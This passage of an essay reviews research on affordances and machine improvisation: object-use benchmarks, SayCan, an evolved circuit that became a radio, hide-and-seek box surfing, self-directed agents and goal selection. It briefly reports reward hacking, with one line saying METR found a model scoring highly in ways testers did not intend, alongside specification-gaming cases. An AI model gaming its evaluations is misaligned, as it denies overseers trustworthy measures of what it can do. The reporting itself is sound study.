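|---|---|---|---|
| What the object allows in general | 2% | 15% | 82–86% |
| Misleading appearance | 45% | 70% | 84–87% |
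| Depends on time | 1% | 13% | 81–84% |
| Depends on culture | under 1% | 25% | 79–85% |
| Depends on the person | under 1% | 12% | 76–82% |

The last row is the closest to Gibson's idea that an affordance depends on a particular body, and it has the lowest model score. But the scoring makes the gap between models and people look bigger than it is. Suppose a question has five options and a model judges each one separately. To get all five right 15% of the time, it must judge each option correctly 68% of the time. A person who gets 84% of the questions right must judge each option correctly 97% of the time. The difference is still large, but the per-option figures give a better idea of its size.

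The questions were also bound to be hard for models, because experts kept revising them until a model failed. Some are barely about affordances. The sample question that Wang and colleagues print is about a compass, and its options include that it helps with navigation and that it works by the Earth's magnetic field. Someone who knows what compasses are for could answer this without considering what else a small round object allows. The newest models in the test date from April 2025, so the scores are mainly useful as history.

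*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports a more recent test in which people also did better than models. Eleven people averaged 91%. The test measured a related ability, understanding how things move and what people in a scene intend, so it is only indirect evidence about affordances.

A model can also score well without using the picture. When shown a knife and asked which part to hold, it can answer "the handle" from the question alone. A benchmark that doesn't check for this may be measuring what the model has read. *GroundBench* (2026) checks in two ways. It removes the picture to see how well the model does from the words alone, and it asks about the same object with a different action, such as cutting instead of holding, to see whether the answer changes as it should.

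### What a robot can do from here

A robot has a body, so some actions are possible for it and others aren't. In 2022 Google researchers built a system called SayCan around this fact. A person gives an instruction, and a language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for carrying it out. A second program, trained on attempts at those skills, estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at each one from where it is now. The robot picks the skill with the highest product:

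score = (chance that the skill helps) × (chance that the robot succeeds at it)

Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model gives "wipe the table" a score of 0.5 and "pick up the sponge" 0.4. But the robot isn't holding a sponge, so its chance of wiping successfully is only 0.1, while its chance of picking up the sponge is 0.8. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.05 for wiping and 0.32 for picking up the sponge, so the robot picks up the sponge first.

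SayCan's score for how useful a skill would be comes mostly from human writing, while its estimate of whether the skill will succeed comes from trials. Only the estimate of success depends on the robot's own body and skills, so it is closer to Gibson's idea of an affordance. The robot would still clean up a spill only because somebody asked it to. In a test kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of instructions but completed only 74%, so some suitable plans failed when the robot carried them out.

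### New uses for familiar objects

In one early test of improvisation, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023, *Imitation versus Innovation*) asked children, adults and several language models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For example, someone who wants to draw a circle without a compass can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose objects that would work, like the teapot. The models were good at saying which objects belong together, but worse than people at choosing the substitute.

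*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) asked for whole solutions to a collection of 1,683 problems. It is named after a television hero who escapes from trouble with whatever is lying around. One problem calls for using a wine bottle as a rolling pin. GPT-4 wrote the problems and made them harder by ruling out the easy solutions and adding useless objects. People checked them and found that 22% had no solution.

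On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen person's answer was right 65% of the time, while most of the models were right between 35% and 42% of the time. But when Tian and colleagues collected several answers per problem, GPT-4 was slightly better than people at finding workable solutions, though its solutions were often clumsy. People did better overall because GPT-4 rarely identified unsolvable problems. Tian and colleagues suggest that functional fixedness may have hindered people.

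GPT-4 also proposed things that don't work, such as lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks. It did relatively well on gardening and fishing, which many people know little about, and relatively badly on household problems. One would expect this if it drew on a great deal of reading and had no experience of handling objects. Rolling out dough with a bottle is an old kitchen trick, so a model that suggests it may have read about it.

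### The right object and the wrong part

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tried to make the answers easier to check. They had GPT-5.2 list the parts of about 3,800 household objects, the properties of each part and what each part could be used for. They worked backwards from a use to a problem. For example, if the tip of a key can pry open a sealed box, the problem is to open the box without a knife, and the key is one of several objects available. A model has to name both the right object and the right part.

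Ten models chose the right object 51% of the time on average, and the right object and part 19% of the time. Random guessing would find the right object about 14% of the time and both about 2% of the time, since each problem has 3 to 12 wrong objects and an object has about seven parts. The models did worse when the intended use was rare, which suggests that familiarity helps them a lot. GPT-5.2 scored 18%, behind the much smaller Qwen3-32B at 26%.

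GPT-5.2's low score is odd, because it wrote the problems and the answers. Perhaps a puzzle is easier to write from its answer than to solve, or perhaps many of the problems have several good answers and only one counts. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object altogether, another language model still gave its proposed actions 4.3 out of 5 for feasibility, compared with 4.4 when it chose the right object and part. That judge nearly always preferred the official answer when given both, but the researchers had also given it the official justification. They did try to remove problems with better alternative answers, again using a language model to decide. Their main results compare only models, and people might well choose a different part too, so it is hard to tell whether 19% is low.

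In a second version of the test, models had to ask for each object's description instead of seeing them all at once. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14% to 8%. It usually answered after two or three turns, though it could easily have asked for more descriptions. When it chose the wrong object, it had read the description of the right one only 8% of the time. The cockatoos and young crows that put objects together for fun explore far more than this, and they do it before they have a problem to solve.

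*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds pictures to problems of this kind. It warns that a model may suggest a plausible use without checking that the part has the necessary properties. A person who picked up a key to pry open a box would quickly find out if the key was made of soft plastic.

### Trying the answers with real objects

Tian and colleagues' judges read the solutions and decided whether they would work, and the judge in CreativityBench was a language model. Trying a solution is a better test than either. Some demonstrations have used robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2, a model that turns pictures and instructions into robot movements, had to choose something to use as a hammer. It picked up a rock, but didn't have to hit a nail with it. The same year Mengdi Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 plan for real robots. A four-legged robot pushed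 a surfboard across the gap between two sofas and walked over it, and a robot arm used a hammer to pull a milk carton within reach. The researchers described the objects and the robot's skills to GPT-4 in text, so it didn't have to detect that the surfboard was flat and long enough.

These cases show that a written plan for a new use can work in the world. They don't show how often such plans work, because the researchers chose a few tasks that suited their robots. A better check would be to have someone try a random sample of the answers that judges called feasible. Many of the problems need only household objects, so this wouldn't be expensive.

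*VLMgineer* (2025) describes a system that makes new tools instead of finding new uses for existing ones. A vision-language model designs a tool and the movements for using it, and an evolutionary search repeatedly changes the designs and keeps the better ones. The resulting tools outperformed human-made ones on a set of everyday robot tasks. This isn't improvisation in the sense of the candle problem, because the system can make tools of any shape. But it shows one way to avoid a weakness of the written tests, since the model's first idea only has to be good enough to improve on.

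### The circuit that became a radio

Some of the clearest cases of machines finding new uses are older than language models and involve no human text at all. In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, described an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which tries out many random designs, keeps the best ones, and mixes and alters them to make the next generation. Each design was a list of switch settings that connected ten transistors on a real circuit board. The computer set the switches, measured the output and gave the circuit a score:

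$\text{score} = a + k\,\frac{f_{min}}{f_{max}}\,\left(f_{target} - |f_{target} - f|\right)$

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 quick readings, so a steady signal scores higher. Below 60 Hz, only the strength counted. The target was 25,000 Hz. A steady signal at that frequency scores *a* + 25,000*k*, while one that wanders between 20,000 and 30,000 Hz gets two-thirds as much for its frequency.

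Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. In some of the others, the circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, by amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a sensitive receiver needs. The board's designer had included the tracks to carry current between components. The program had no information that the tracks could pick up radio waves, or that any were present.

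Other circuits also relied on equipment that happened to be around them. One stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Another worked only while connected to the oscilloscope the researchers used to examine it.

The scoring rule explains why the search produced a radio. In early trials, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search made no progress because random circuits rarely oscillate. He therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search something to improve on. This supports Roli and colleagues' point about the robot with the coconut, that blind trial and error needs some sign of progress. But the extra reward, meant to guide the search towards an oscillator, also guided it towards an amplifier, and the rule did not require a circuit to produce its own signal.

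### Riding on boxes

In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders scored when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers scored when they could see a hider. The playing area contained boxes and ramps that agents could move or lock in place, but they got no reward for using them.

The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes. The seekers then learned to push ramps against the walls and climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could start. After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers discovered they could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers hadn't expected this, but the simulation let agents move themselves, and the box with them, even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they hid.

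Agents built on language models also sometimes get high scores in ways their testers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done this.

### What this does to the claim that algorithms can't improvise

Roli and colleagues argued that an algorithm can find a use for an object only if the algorithm's categories and rules already imply that use. Layzell's program is a good test of this claim because its categories were about as fixed as they could be. It worked with switch settings and scores, which don't imply that a circuit board can be an aerial, yet the search found that use.

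They could reply that the physical circuit did the interesting part, not the algorithm. In a sense it did, but a person who discovers that an engine block can crack coconuts also depends on the engine block. The algorithm generated arrangements, the physical world determined what they did, and the algorithm kept the ones that worked. Schiller's chimpanzees, which fitted sticks together with no food to reach, also tried arrangements and the physical world determined the results, but it isn't obvious that they kept the ones that worked.

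Bird and Layzell would accept part of the impossibility argument, though. They think it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a new kind of sensor, because the programmer has to specify in advance how each part of the simulated world can affect the agent. When they simulated their successful oscillators, the simulated versions didn't oscillate. A simulated circuit could have picked up radio waves from a neighbouring computer only if the programmer had included the waves in the simulation.

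The hide-and-seek agents are a weaker counterexample because they never left their simulation. Programmers had written the rule that let the agents ride on boxes, without noticing that it did. Roli and colleagues can therefore call box riding a construction from the existing LEGO bricks. But nobody had listed this use of the boxes, and finding such uses is most of what people mean by improvising.

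So the broad claim is wrong, at least for an algorithm that can test its solutions on real objects. But machines and people still improvise differently. The genetic algorithm learned nothing general about aerials and would have had to start again on a new problem, whereas a person who had discovered one aerial could look for another. The seekers needed more games than any person could play in a lifetime. Language models, by contrast, can apply general knowledge to a new problem at the first attempt, but the written tests don't let them try the key to see whether it is strong enough. Systems such as VLMgineer combine general knowledge with testing, so they are the best place to look for improvisation that is both quick and new.

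None of these systems chose the goal it improvised towards. Layzell wanted an oscillator, Baker and colleagues wrote the rules of the game, and in the written problems someone else needed the box open. The radio scored well without doing what its designer intended, which was a problem for him but not for the circuit.

### Agents without a task

If people supply the goals in most tests, an obvious experiment is to supply none. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six language models from four companies a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and a program passed the model's output from one cycle to the next.

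In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. In one, OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. It proposed adding a second scent that warns ants away, worked out some mathematics for this, wrote a program it could not run, and found four mistakes in it. In four other runs, the model experimented on itself. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. The remaining seven runs turned to philosophy, mostly about what kind of thing the model was. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.1 arrived at von Uexküll's idea of the umwelt.

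GPT-5 and o3 pursued projects in all six of their runs, and Opus did philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider takes this as evidence of stable tendencies, which he attributes to training on human text and not to self-awareness. The settings may have contributed, because he ran the models with little or no randomness in their choice of words, which makes similar runs more likely. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 had no such randomness either and it did something different in each of its three runs.

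These agents' goals were influenced by their instructions, which told them that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. By exploring, they came close to doing what they were told. The operator's replies also influenced them. When the agent in the Opus run asked about its conversation with the operator as a kind of game, the operator answered that it couldn't be an infinite game because he was mortal, and the agent then wrote about how limits create meaning. A useful control would be to change the instructions, for example by removing every mention of exploration, and see which tendencies remain.

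No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep itself running after the session ended. This fits the view that they had nothing at stake, but ten cycles is a short time, and they had few ways to try. A person left alone in a room with a notebook would eventually get hungry or want to go home. These agents had no such internal signals, and they would have done nothing without the program that restarted them every cycle.

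### Which potion to brew

A more controlled experiment gave people and models the same goals to choose from. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, 175 people played a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, a player picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The recipes never changed, and some of the longer ones built on shorter ones. Nobody was paid for learning them. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes a player could work out from the others.

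People tended to learn one recipe after another and then cycle through them for practice. They brewed the potion they had chosen on 40% of turns and got 64% right in the test on the six familiar potions. They spread their choices slightly more widely than someone who picked equally among five of the six. An earlier analysis of the same people found that their choices were partly explained by learning progress, the measure that many autotelic agents use.

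The researchers ran five models 50 times each on a text version of the game. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B brewed successfully more often than people did, but did much worse in the test because they had found a recipe that worked and kept making it. Most of the models also preferred the easier potions, and several favoured whichever potion came first in the list, which people didn't do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, learned nearly every recipe and chose easy potions about as often as people, though its choices were still less varied overall. Telling models to behave like student volunteers made little difference.

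This illustrates why ability and motivation need separate tests. GPT-5 would have ranked ahead of people if scored only on successful brewing, and only the surprise test showed how little it had tried to learn. The gap between its brewing and its test score shrank somewhat when the researchers had it reason step by step, so part of the problem may have been that it didn't think enough about what to do next.

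The models' behavior may also reflect a different interpretation of the game. If the point is to brew as many potions as possible, it makes sense to repeat an easy recipe, and GPT-5 did that well. The instructions left the point open for people too, but a person who has made the same potion thirty times gets bored. If people moved on because they were bored, they differed from the models in having an internal reason to stop, not in how well they judged which goals were worthwhile. Researchers could test this by telling both groups plainly that the point was to learn all the recipes, or that it wasn't.

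The experiment also tested a narrow kind of choice, because the players picked from a list that somebody else had written, whereas the adults in the simulated bedroom invented their games. The models in the experiment are no longer the newest, but the researchers also tested the later GPT-5.4 on the same screen that people used, and it didn't change their conclusions.

### Who decides what to work on

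Outside experiments, people usually still choose the goals, even where AI systems do much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting about three working days of effort from agents for every working day from a person. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

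OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal part of it. The company made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary. The planning figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts words or fragments of words, and deciding what to work on takes far fewer words than writing the code, for people as well as agents. An agent could make an important choice in one sentence while barely changing the percentage.

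The line between carrying out a goal and choosing one isn't sharp. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a training run faster. The agent has to decide whether to look for wasted memory, rewrite some code or test a different setting, and it may work on each of these for hours. These are goals because the agent acts to achieve them, though it has them only because of the researcher's request. A better measure of who chooses goals would be how often researchers take up projects that an agent proposed without being asked for ideas, and how often they would have thought of those projects anyway.
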